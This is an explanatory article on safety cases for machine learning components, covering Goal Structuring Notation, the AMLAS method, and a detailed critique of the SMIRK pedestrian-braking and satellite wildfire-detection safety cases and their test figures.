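# Published safety cases for machine learning components and what they revealed

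## What a safety case for a learned component contains

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations require safety cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control, and engineers in rail, aerospace and defence also write them. The UK Ministry of Defence uses this definition in its guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), which adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

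Engineers have recently begun writing safety cases for machine learning components. Such a component is the part of a larger system whose behaviour was learned from data, together with the software directly around it. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and a network that detects fires in satellite images. The few safety cases that are public let outsiders see which claims the authors could support and where their evidence was insufficient.

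In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a missed pedestrian. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (types of road, weather, time of day) in which the system is meant to work and for which the safety case holds.

### Claims, evidence and a small example

A safety case starts with a claim that is usually too broad for any single test to settle. Its authors break that claim into narrower ones, and break those down again, until a test report, an analysis or an expert review can support each of the narrowest claims. Many authors draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation developed at the University of York in the early 1990s.

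The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the six main elements of GSN. A goal is a claim. A strategy describes the reasoning that links a claim to the claims below it, and a solution refers to evidence. Context sets the scope of a claim, a justification gives the reason for a choice, and an assumption is a statement deliberately left unsupported.

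Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a camera-based sign detector on a self-driving car. They begin with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a comparison with a careful and competent human driver could supply. The number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance then gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. Frame rate, top speed and worst-case braking turn that chance into a requirement on individual camera frames. Written out in words, a small GSN structure with their numbers looks like this:

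- Goal 1: The sign detector meets the stop-sign safety requirements allocated to it, on the roads where the car will drive.
- Context for Goal 1: descriptions of the car, the detector and the operational design domain.
- Assumption for Goal 1: the engineers responsible for the whole car have identified the right requirements.
- Strategy: argue separately about missed, false and misplaced signs.
- Goal 2: The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where one stands within 80 metres.
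- Goal 3: The probability of reporting a stop sign that is not there is below 1% in each frame.
- Goal 4: The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
- Solution for Goals 2, 3 and 4: results from running the finished detector on images that its developers have never seen.

A missed sign is a false negative and a phantom sign is a false positive. Anyone who draws this structure in GSN is asserting that Goals 2, 3 and 4 are together enough to establish Goal 1, but as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses, drawing it does not make that true. Readers have to judge whether it is, and Goal 2 gives them a reason for doubt. If the testers pool all their frames, a detector could score 95% while missing one sign in twenty in every frame that shows it, and the car would drive straight through the junction where that sign stands. Safety engineers call this a defeater,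 meaning a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them.

### Why older software arguments do not transfer

Engineers wrote safety cases for software long before machine learning became common. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) identifies three assumptions behind the older methods and argues that none holds for learned software.

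The older methods assume that developers refine requirements step by step down to the code, so an assessor can trace a rule about when to brake to the lines that implement it. A learned detector gets its definition of a pedestrian from training examples rather than from lines someone wrote, so the requirement "recognise pedestrians" has no smaller parts to trace.

They also assume that a person can read and analyse the finished code. A neural network's behaviour is encoded in its weights, often millions of numbers, and an assessor can learn very little from reading them.

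The remaining assumption concerns test coverage. Testers of conventional software can measure what share of the program's statements or branches their tests have run, so they can see when a branch is untested. A typical image network performs much the same arithmetic on every picture, so one picture can run nearly all of the code. Some researchers instead track which artificial neurons respond to the test inputs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, accept that this helps find unusual inputs but note that it is not strictly analogous to the older measures.

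Aviation has the same problem. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from April 2021, explains why engineers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for filling this gap. Developers follow it while they build the component, and each of its six stages produces one part of the argument. The 2021 version lists 34 lettered items. Six are blank argument patterns in GSN, and six are the arguments developers make by filling them in. The other 22 are descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs, test results and the model itself.

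Scoping sets the top claim, that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The supporting documents describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role. At this point the requirements would apply equally to a component without machine learning. A backup sensor or a human supervisor can reduce the demands on the component, although developers must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

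In the requirements stage, developers restate each allocated requirement as an ML safety requirement, which is a measurable property of the model, such as a maximum miss rate. They must show that the restated requirement preserves the original intent, using evidence from expert review or simulation, and later show through testing that the model meets it. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when inputs differ somewhat from the training data.

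This translation is easy to get wrong. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, yet a plain accuracy score counts the two errors equally. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance. But in their example they express the three stop-sign requirements as one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines missed, false and misplaced detections. A score of 0.90 does not by itself guarantee that any of the three limits is met, and they accept that developers would have to show separately that the limits hold.

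The data stage supports the claim that the data are sufficient to develop and check the model. Developers prepare three datasets: development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data, which they keep out of development and use only to check the finished model. They also write data requirements under four headings.

- Relevant data match the setting of use. In the stop-sign example the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that do not appear on British roads.
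- Complete data cover the conditions that the robustness requirements list. For the stop signs these are levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, which multiply out to 1,728 combinations before anyone strikes out the impossible ones. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones.
- Balanced data contain enough samples of each class or group, though not necessarily equal numbers. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients.
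- Accurate data carry correct labels and measurements. In one study of retinal images, the same model made 30% fewer errors once three specialists had settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

The evidence consists of a report justifying the data requirements, a log of how the team collected and altered the data, and the results of checking the data against the requirements. The check for completeness covers only the conditions someone has listed. If nobody listed snow on the sign, the check will not reveal that images of it are missing. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify these data requirements from a safety perspective as an open problem.

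Evidence from model learning supports the claim that the team developed the model adequately. Internal test results show whether a candidate meets the ML safety requirements, and a development log records why the team chose the model type, settings and training process. Several candidates usually pass, and choosing between them is a safety decision because it means deciding how many false positives to accept in exchange for fewer false negatives.

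The verification claim is that the model meets each ML safety requirement on inputs not used in its development. People independent of the developers gather these inputs and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The data need not be balanced or complete, and they contain more hard cases than normal use would. The failure rate on them is therefore a poor estimate of the failure rate in service, which depends on the operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs in real use).

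Some teams can add mathematical proofs, typically that small changes to a given image will not change the model's answer. These methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. The results can also be hard to interpret. For example, an engineer can learn little about how a model will perform in rain from a proof that its answer stays the same when pixel values change by up to 0.06.

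At the deployment stage, the team argues that the original safety requirements still hold once the model runs inside the real system. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team repeats its verification tests on that hardware. The 2021 guidance calls for a log of predicted errors and a set of operational scenarios for testing. The 2025 version places more emphasis on a log of deployment assumptions and a report on whether the hardware and software meet them.

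Both versions also call for monitoring after release. A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and can trigger a safe response. One kind is an anomaly detector, a second model or a rule that rejects inputs unlike the training data.

### What AMLAS takes as given

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, and assumes they are correct. This assumption is explicit in the argument pattern, and the safety case for the whole system is supposed to justify it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a risk target could come from the performance of an existing system, a published standard, or the judgement of people who know the setting. The six stages do not test that choice. If the hazard analysis left something out or set the tolerable miss rate too high, a team could complete every stage and still produce a safety argument for an unsafe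 component.

There is some evidence that this worry arises in practice. Paterson and colleagues report that hazards the designers had not identified emerged during deployment of an AI tool for prostate cancer diagnosis and led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. AMLAS also depends on a full description of the operating environment, and how to show that such a description is complete is still a research question. The method mainly addresses models trained once on labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and does not cover large language models.

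### Which cases are complete and public

A safety case for a learned component is complete if its argument connects the top claim about the component to actual results without gaps. It is public if outsiders can read both the argument and those results. Much of what has been published as a safety case does not meet both conditions.

A template has the structure of an argument with the particulars left blank. Dong and colleagues, for example, published one that uses fault trees to estimate failure probabilities. A framework, such as AMLAS or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), sets out what developers should do. Worked illustrations come closer to a safety case, but BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), which applies the ISO document to an object detector, openly omits some of the ISO document's requirements. ASEMS distinguishes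 the safety case from a "safety case report", which summarises the arguments and evidence. Driverless-car companies have mostly published summaries and frameworks.

Most of the complete safety cases are for demonstrators. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the code and the entire argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. Hawkins and colleagues describe their 2023 wildfire case as the first fully developed one for a learned component, although the earlier SMIRK case may also qualify. Their detector had not yet flown, the safety case for the wider alert system was out of scope, and the data sets are available only on request. Both cases are complete only in their argument about the component, and neither system had a service record against which to check that argument.

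York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy has a web page for the method, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, that points to these two cases and to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues also describe a system for taxiing uncrewed aircraft and the prostate cancer tool, which is already in clinical use.

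| Case | Sector | Maturity | Form of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK pedestrian braking | Road vehicles | Simulated | Full AMLAS argument in GSN, published with the code |
| Wildfire detection | Satellites | Prototype | Full AMLAS argument in GSN, with deployment evidence limited to integration tests |
| Taxiing aircraft | Aviation | Prototype | Dynamic safety case, linked to runtime monitors and recovery mechanisms |
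| AI Clinician | Hospitals | Prototype | AMLAS applied to a model that learned by reinforcement |
| Prostate cancer diagnosis | Hospitals | In use, with trials under way | AMLAS, with the hazard analysis reopened after deployment |

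## Pedestrian emergency braking in a simulator

SMIRK is a pedestrian braking system that runs in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that leads the project, warns that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. RISE and several engineering companies built it because researchers had no fully open example of a learned driving component with its safety case. Borg and colleagues published detailed test results with the safety argument, so readers can recalculate many of the figures and compare them with the claims.

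### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK works in five steps:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. SMIRK goes on to the next step if the answer is under four seconds.
2. YOLOv5, an open-source object detection network, searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds.
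3. An anomaly detector checks the contents of the box and can reject the detection.
4. A set of hand-written rules checks that the result is physically plausible. One rule is that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a small set of numbers (here 1,024) and then rebuilds the picture from them. The team trained it on the same images as the pedestrian detector. It rebuilds pictures similar to those images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests unfamiliar input. Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian in the first frame, the car will not brake for that person.

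Borg and colleagues chose a very small operational design domain with easy conditions so that they could finish a complete safety case, and they report that it was still a large piece of work. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and open fields on both sides. The day is clear, the sun is overhead, and there is no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright, and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

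RISE followed AMLAS for the learned component and ISO 21448 for the system around it. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for instance because a detector is not good enough. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, and RISE assumed that SMIRK's developers comply with it.

Under SOTIF, developers test known hazardous scenarios and then search for unknown ones. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the standard, in which a detector ignores a person on a skateboard because the pedestrians in its training data moved more slowly. SMIRK's tests were unlikely to reveal an unforeseen case like that, because only what the team has scripted appears in the simulator.

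### From a hazard to a number

The project partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone. They call the second hazard ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one that the driver can usually control by braking. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

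One requirement covers both hazards: SMIRK must brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The part of the argument about missed pedestrians then runs as follows:

- Hazard: SMIRK fails to brake for a pedestrian.
- Requirement on the component: it identifies the pedestrian whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to collision.
- Measurable requirement: it identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
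- Test result: 94.4% on the verification data, with the anomaly detector switched on.

The 80-metre range fits the rest of the design, because a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The 93% has a weaker basis. Borg and colleagues adapted their performance requirements from a 2020 paper by Gauerhof and colleagues on detecting pedestrians at crossings, and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. In the first version of their paper, from April 2022, they say only that they reused these sources. They later added that they had validated the figure for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests.

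Those checks can show that SMIRK is able to reach 93% and that it then brakes in the tested scenarios, but not that missing the other 7% is acceptable. SMIRK's safety case sets no limit comparable to the stop-sign example's tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, so a reader cannot tell how many collisions a 93% detector would allow.

The 94.4% figure is also inaccurate, but it understates SMIRK's performance. Borg and colleagues divided the number of correct detections by the number of all images in range, including those with no pedestrian. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in 98.0% of the images that showed one.

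### Eight figures and five shapes

The training and test images come from the simulator's catalogue of objects. The team placed eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance from the car. To represent things that are not pedestrians, they used five plain geometric shapes in 20 scenarios each. They then divided the images by figure:

| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
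|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This split makes the verification test harder and therefore more informative, because every figure and shape in it is new to the model. A random split would have put nearly identical pictures of the same person in both the training and verification data.

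Borg and colleagues trained the model on two men, one woman and no children, which also weakens the claim that the data are balanced. They compared their figures with Swedish accident statistics and gave children 12.5% of the pedestrian data, close to the 12% share of children and teenagers in fatal accidents, but all the pictures of children are in the verification data.

### Results on the verification data

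Engineers from Infotiv, a company in the project that had no part in developing the model, ran the tests on 208,884 verification images. The main results were:

| Requirement | Limit in results table | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
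| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone had too many false positives. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets every requirement once the anomaly detector is added. The component's largest error in locating pedestrians was 12.8 cm, well within the limit of 50 cm.

The false positive rate of 0.21% makes the pedestrian detector look better than it is, because the rate is calculated over all the verification images. About 97% of these contain a pedestrian, and most of the rest show empty road. Subtracting the results for the three human figures from the totals leaves only 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, on which the detector produced 456 false positives.

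The team set the pedestrian detector's confidence threshold to meet the 0.1% limit on the development data, but the detector exceeded the limit on both later data sets, which contained new shapes. Protection against ghost braking therefore depends almost entirely on the anomaly detector, which rejected every cube and pyramid. The evidence for this protection comes from plain shapes, while the hazard the team described involves animals and real traffic cones.

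The paper gives two different limits for the requirement in the last row of the table. The text requires that SMIRK miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences, so 1% of sequences may fail, but the results table allows 3%. With the anomaly detector on, 2.3% failed, so SMIRK meets the limit in the table but not the one in the text. Without the anomaly detector, it would meet both. The April 2022 version has the same two limits and the same result, and Borg and colleagues do not explain why the limits differ.

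### What the anomaly detector cost

The anomaly detector caused many more missed pedestrians on the verification data than internal testing had suggested. In internal testing, it raised the number missed within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time left to brake, from 173 to 193. On the verification data, it raised that number from 165 to 2,927. (One table in the paper has 2,972, but only 2,927 agrees with the number of pedestrian images.)

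Borg and colleagues also report results for particular groups of pedestrians, and the additional misses are very unevenly spread:

| Group in the verification data | Misses, pedestrian detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 54 | 2,600 |
| Females | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The anomaly detector's apparent discrimination against men is more likely due to the construction worker's appearance than to his sex. Each group in this data set consists of a single figure, and the construction worker is the only adult male. None of the three figures in the training data wore work clothes, and an anomaly detector is supposed to reject inputs unlike its training data. In the internal tests, where the man wore business-casual clothes, the detector added ten misses for the man and eleven for the woman.

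The effect is large enough to matter for the safety claim. Borg and colleagues do not break down the worker's results by distance, but all three figures went through the same scenarios, so about a third of the images of pedestrians within 50 metres should show him. On that estimate, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of his images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. One robustness requirement is that SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. The average miss rate over the three figures is well within the limit and hides this failure.

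Borg and colleagues tested the limits separately for children, whom they describe as the most troublesome group. Nearly all the missed children were more than 80 metres away and so outside the operational design domain. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed children in only 0.81% of images. Borg and colleagues did not run the same check for the construction worker, and he does not appear in their log of known errors.

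The log includes occluded pedestrians, which in these tests means people cut off by the edge of the picture, as when someone is walking into view, because the simulated road has nothing to hide behind. The pedestrian detector missed the person in 16% of these images on its own, and in 22% with the anomaly detector. Its 165 misses among occluded pedestrians equal its total misses within 50 metres, which suggests that nearly every close-range miss was of a person only partly in view. Based on their earlier research, Borg and colleagues had expected a weakness with occluded pedestrians. It would matter more in a town, where people step out from between parked cars.

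They also found that the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres. They attribute the problem to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Results improved with longer cut-offs, but these would have left more of the road without protection. Within 10 metres, only the pedestrian detector and the hand-written rules can now prevent full braking for an unfamiliar object.

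The team also had to choose which part of the image to give the autoencoder. They first used the whole image, which worked well for detecting big changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone on the road changed so little of the image that the autoencoder did not react to it. They then tried several ways of cropping the image around the detected object, and got the best results by stretching the contents of the bounding box to the proportions of an average pedestrian. Borg and colleagues expect future systems to combine different views, since cropping helps with cones but works poorly for detecting fog.

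It is hard to tell from these results whether the anomaly detector makes SMIRK safer overall. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false positive removed. That ratio reflects a data set full of pedestrians. On a real country road, pedestrians might be a small minority of the objects that trigger the radar, and false positives would then matter more. The team would need an operational profile and an estimate of the harm from each kind of error to settle the question, and the safety case contains neither.

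### When a model error is not a braking error

The false positives in these tables can include real pedestrians whom the model detected but outlined with an inaccurate box, so not all of them are cases in which SMIRK would brake for nothing. Testers compare the box the model draws with the correct box by dividing the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover together, a measure called intersection over union. Borg and colleagues accept a detection if the result is at least 0.5 and count it as a false positive if it is lower.

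A model can therefore detect a real pedestrian and still have the detection counted as a false positive because the box is poorly drawn. In one example, the model's box is much too small, largely because the correct box extends down to include what is probably a single pixel of the person. Distant children cause the same problem, since they occupy only a few pixels. If one of these people were on a collision course, braking would be the right response.

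Missed detections can also be less serious than they look. The camera supplies ten images a second, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may find the same person in the next, which is why there is a requirement about five-frame windows. But SMIRK ignores an object once the autoencoder has rejected it, so if the autoencoder wrongly rejects a pedestrian, later images can't correct the error. The share of encounters in which this happens before braking starts would be the more useful figure, but Borg and colleagues do not report it.

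For these reasons they argue that tests on single images are not enough and that developers must also test the complete system.

### Tests of the whole system

For the system tests, the team varied the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car. A software tool selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, and a similar procedure for the geometric shapes selected 13 of 324. The aim was to include every pair of values at least once, for example a child and a fast car. Engineers often use this method because many faults show up when two conditions coincide, although it can miss faults that occur only when three coincide.

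The 25 pedestrian scenarios cannot cover every pair of figure and walking direction, because six figures and five directions make 30 pairs. In the published list, only the woman in business clothes comes straight towards the car, and only two of the six figures walk straight away from it.

SMIRK started to brake in the first possible frame in all 25 scenarios, and it avoided a collision in 23. The two collisions were:

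- A woman starts 20 metres away and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (about 58 km/h). The car hits her at 15.99 metres per second.
- A woman starts 15 metres away and walks diagonally towards a car travelling at 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h). The car hits her at 3.11 metres per second.

Neither collision counts as a failed test, because the requirement is to begin braking, not to avoid every impact. The second result shows how useful braking can be even when it comes too late to stop the car. The first result is puzzling because the car was about one second from hitting the woman, and full braking for even part of that time should have reduced its speed by much more than 0.01 metres per second. Borg and colleagues note that the car barely slowed down but do not explain why.

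SMIRK never braked for a shape. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings, and SMIRK passed again. It took at most 51.6 milliseconds to process an image, within the required limit of 100.

These tests support the claim that the parts of SMIRK work together, but they are much weaker evidence about rare errors. The construction worker appears in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time. If the autoencoder wrongly rejects him in roughly one image in twelve, SMIRK would still brake in all four scenarios most of the time.

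### What the team learned

One of the lessons Borg and colleagues draw from the project concerns negative examples, the images that teach a model what is not a pedestrian. A camera on a real road records bins, signposts, shadows and animals without anyone planning it. In the simulator, the background hardly changed apart from the clouds, and the model could not distinguish people from simple shapes until the team added pictures of cylinders to the training data. This lack of variety helps explain why the pedestrian detector did so badly on pyramids. Borg and colleagues say it is an open question how to write data requirements for negative examples when all the data are synthetic.

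The measurements confused people within the project. Newcomers asked how a pedestrian whom the model had detected could be a false positive. Some also expected a false positive rate, which cannot be calculated for this kind of detector because there is no sensible way to count the places in a picture where it correctly found nothing. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training so that everyone interprets the results the same way. They use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

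Choosing the final model also involved a safety judgement. During training, YOLOv5 produces a series of candidate models and keeps the one with the best score. By default, 90% of that score comes from an average over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, so tightly drawn boxes score higher. The team used the 0.5 threshold alone because the result was easier to interpret. They considered including fairness between groups of pedestrians but left it out to keep the score simple.

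The simulated radar is another limitation, because it takes a sensor expert to judge whether its signals are realistic, whereas anyone can judge a simulated pedestrian by looking at it. The team gave all the pedestrians, including the child, the same radar signature, and gave all the shapes one simplified spherical signature. Since the radar triggers everything else that SMIRK does, Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signals might have changed the system test results.

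The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. The project went ahead after the team added disclaimers and removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. Companies with real products on the road have far more to lose, which may be one reason so few of them publish complete safety cases.

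### Claims about SMIRK and later use

Borg and colleagues conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that SMIRK's learned component is safe within its operational design domain. AI Sweden makes a stronger claim in *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets*, the web page where its partners can obtain the images, calling the argument and its 34 supporting documents "proof" that the component has achieved its safety goals. The results do not justify that word. SMIRK performs well on average in a very simple simulated world, but it meets one requirement only under the looser of two published limits, and it probably exceeds the permitted miss rate for one human figure.

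Other researchers have since reused the images. Gu and colleagues wanted to recognise different kinds of pedestrian crossing in video from real cars. They judged that SMIRK's data did not adequately represent city junctions, because every scene has only one pedestrian. They therefore created MoreSMIRK, a set of 104 simulated sequences with up to three people crossing from each side, and matched real crossings against this catalogue.

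SMIRK's original safety case never covered city streets, so their criticism does not count against it, but it does show how little of the argument would hold there. For example, SMIRK ignores an object after the autoencoder rejects it once, and Borg and colleagues justify this rule by pointing out that each scene contains only one object. In a MoreSMIRK scene with six people, the system would have to keep track of which people the autoencoder had rejected, and the team would need new requirements, data and tests to show that it did so reliably.

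## Wildfire detection on board small satellites

Craft Prospect, a satellite company in Glasgow, built a wildfire detector with the University of York in a project called ACTIONS, and Hawkins and colleagues published the safety case in 2023. SMIRK's developers knew exactly where every pedestrian was because they had placed the pedestrians themselves. Craft Prospect trained its detector on real satellite images, so it could not be as certain where the fires were.

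The plan is for eight CubeSats (small satellites of a standard size) to circle the Earth every 94 minutes, each with a camera that records visible and infrared light. A neural network on board searches every image for fire. When it finds one, the satellite sends a short text alert with the time and location to a ground station, which passes it to the emergency services. The team chose to consider Oregon, where wildfires burned 400,000 hectares and killed 11 people in 2020, according to *A Modular Toolbox for On-Board Data Processing and Information Extraction* (Ireland, Donnell and colleagues, 2022).

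Running the network on board saves time because a satellite can send only a limited amount of data each time it passes over its ground station. An image averages 20.4 MB and an alert 5 kB. Sending about 30 images would take a full eight-minute pass, whereas sending 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds. The satellite therefore sends the alerts first and uses the rest of the pass for images of the affected areas.

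Emergency services can already use NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS), which publishes fire detections from larger satellites. It can take up to two days for one of those satellites to return to a given place and about three more hours for the report to arrive, so Hawkins and colleagues put the worst-case delay at around 51 hours.

### Two hazards and four requirements

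The team identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or an alert sends them to a fire that does not exist. A late or misplaced alert counts as the first hazard because it gives the fire more time to grow. False alerts draw crews away from real fires, and operators who receive too many may ignore them or switch the system off.

| System requirement | Comparison with FIRMS | Passed to the learned component? |
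|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | About the same accuracy | In part |
| Warn the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | Much faster in most cases | No |
| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite images | Same miss rate of 5% | In part |
| Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS (52 a month on average) | Same number | In part |

The learned component shares three of these requirements with the rest of the system, which includes the camera, the radio link and the ground station. Hawkins and colleagues did not assign the three-hour limit to the component because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly the alert reaches the ground.

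That division of labour is reasonable, but the published argument does not cover the hardest requirement, the three-hour limit. Ireland and colleagues report that the service would need 188 satellites to meet it with a single ground station, while the safety case describes eight. The safety case also excludes night-time detection, so a fire that starts soon after dark would go unreported until morning, however many satellites were in orbit.

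The 95% requirement counts only fires that the satellite has imaged. The camera takes a picture every five seconds, during which the satellite moves 35.7 km over the ground, but the longer side of each picture covers only 32.5 km. Ireland and colleagues describe the coverage as unbroken, but on these figures there would be an unseen strip at least 3 km wide between pictures, and a fire there would not count as a miss.

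### From the requirements to pixels

The network labels each pixel as fire or not fire, and the resulting map is called a mask. Hawkins and colleagues restated the three shared requirements as properties of the mask and added one on robustness:

- The mask extends less than six pixels beyond the edge of the real fire.
- The component identifies 95% of fires that satisfy the Schroeder conditions, a published set of thresholds for recognising active fires in satellite data.
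- It reports a fire where there is none no more than 52 times a month.
- It does all this across a list of land types, fire sizes, fire intensities, cloud levels, times of day and seasons.

If each pixel covers 30 metres, six pixels come to 180 metres, which leaves 20 metres of the 200-metre requirement for every other source of error, such as errors in the satellite's estimate of where its camera is pointing. Ireland and colleagues report a location accuracy of better than 50 metres in testing. The system easily meets the requirement if that figure includes errors in the mask, but if it covers only the satellite's positioning, the two errors together could exceed 200 metres.

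The second requirement is narrower than the one it came from. The system has to find 95% of all active fires in its images, but the component only has to find 95% of those above the Schroeder thresholds. The list of conditions also excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. Both exclusions remove new fires, the ones an early warning service most needs to find.

### Training images from a different satellite

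The system description names two satellites, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, as sources of training data, but the detailed account of the data mentions only Landsat 8. The developers took labelled images from a large public collection covering South America in 2018, choosing areas such as Chile and Argentina because they contain temperate rainforest. They used three of the ten available bands of light (blue and two in the shortwave infrared). Hawkins and colleagues do not say how many images they trained on.

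A network trained on one camera's pictures may perform worse on another's, because the cameras can differ in sharpness, noise and sensitivity to each colour. Ireland and colleagues explain that the team dealt with this by giving the planned instrument properties similar to Landsat 8's, so that they could train on Landsat 8 images. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the training images are equivalent in size and spectral range to those the CubeSats will produce.

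This is a sensible way to start before there is a satellite, but the equivalence is only a design intention, because the team had no picture from the real camera to compare with the training data. The published figures for the camera's resolution are also inconsistent. The specification gives a finest resolution of 10 metres, but the area of ground in each picture and the stated number of pixels imply pixels 12 to 16 metres wide. Landsat 8's pixels are 30 metres wide, so a fire would span about twice as many pixels across in the new camera's pictures as it did in training. The team could resample the pictures to 30 metres, but Hawkins and colleagues do not describe doing so.

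One of the data requirements is that the training images must match the new camera's height, angle and field of view. The data evaluation does not cover any of these. The images for development, verification and the simulator all came from Landsat 8, which orbits at about 705 km, while the CubeSats would fly at 450 km. Testing the network on Sentinel-2 images would have given some idea of how well it works with a different camera.

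The choice of satellite also limits the conditions that the data can cover. Landsat 8 always passes over a given place at about the same time of day, but the robustness requirement lists early morning, midday and late afternoon. The requirement also lists only one type of forest, temperate rainforest, although much of the forest in eastern Oregon is dry.

The labels are another weak point. The collection's creators labelled the images by applying a set of rules to seven bands of each one, and nobody corrected the results by hand. Hawkins and colleagues compared a subset with the visible images and found a small amount of error, which they accept as normal for a large data set. But their own data requirement says that every image containing a fire must have correct labels. They also warn that the rules may mistake intense heat in towns for fire.

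### Choosing and testing the model

The developers chose U-Net, an established design for labelling pixels. Their first version worked on tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. They attributed this to a lack of training examples in which a tile's edge cuts through a fire, so they cut the training images into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels and adjusted the network to match.

They tested the new version on 1,000 labelled tiles. Its masks closely matched the labels, with an average intersection over union of 0.93. They counted eight false negatives and no false positives, and concluded that the model had found 99.2% of the fires.

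The eight misses are 0.8% of all the tiles, including any without a fire, but the miss rate should be a percentage of only the tiles with a fire. Hawkins and colleagues do not say how many tiles contained one. If fewer than 160 did, the model missed more than the permitted 5%.

The absence of false positives is also partly due to how the team defined them. A tile counted as a false positive only if the overlap for the "not fire" pixels fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the model could mark up to 23 of them as fire in a tile without any fire and still pass. With 30-metre pixels, that is an area of about two hectares, although the component is supposed to report real fires as small as a single pixel.

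Ireland and colleagues report what appear to be the same results with the two error rates reversed, with no missed fires and a 0.8% error rate on tiles without fire. One of the papers has probably swapped the two kinds of error. Each kind corresponds to a different hazard, so a reader of the safety case would need to know which version is right.

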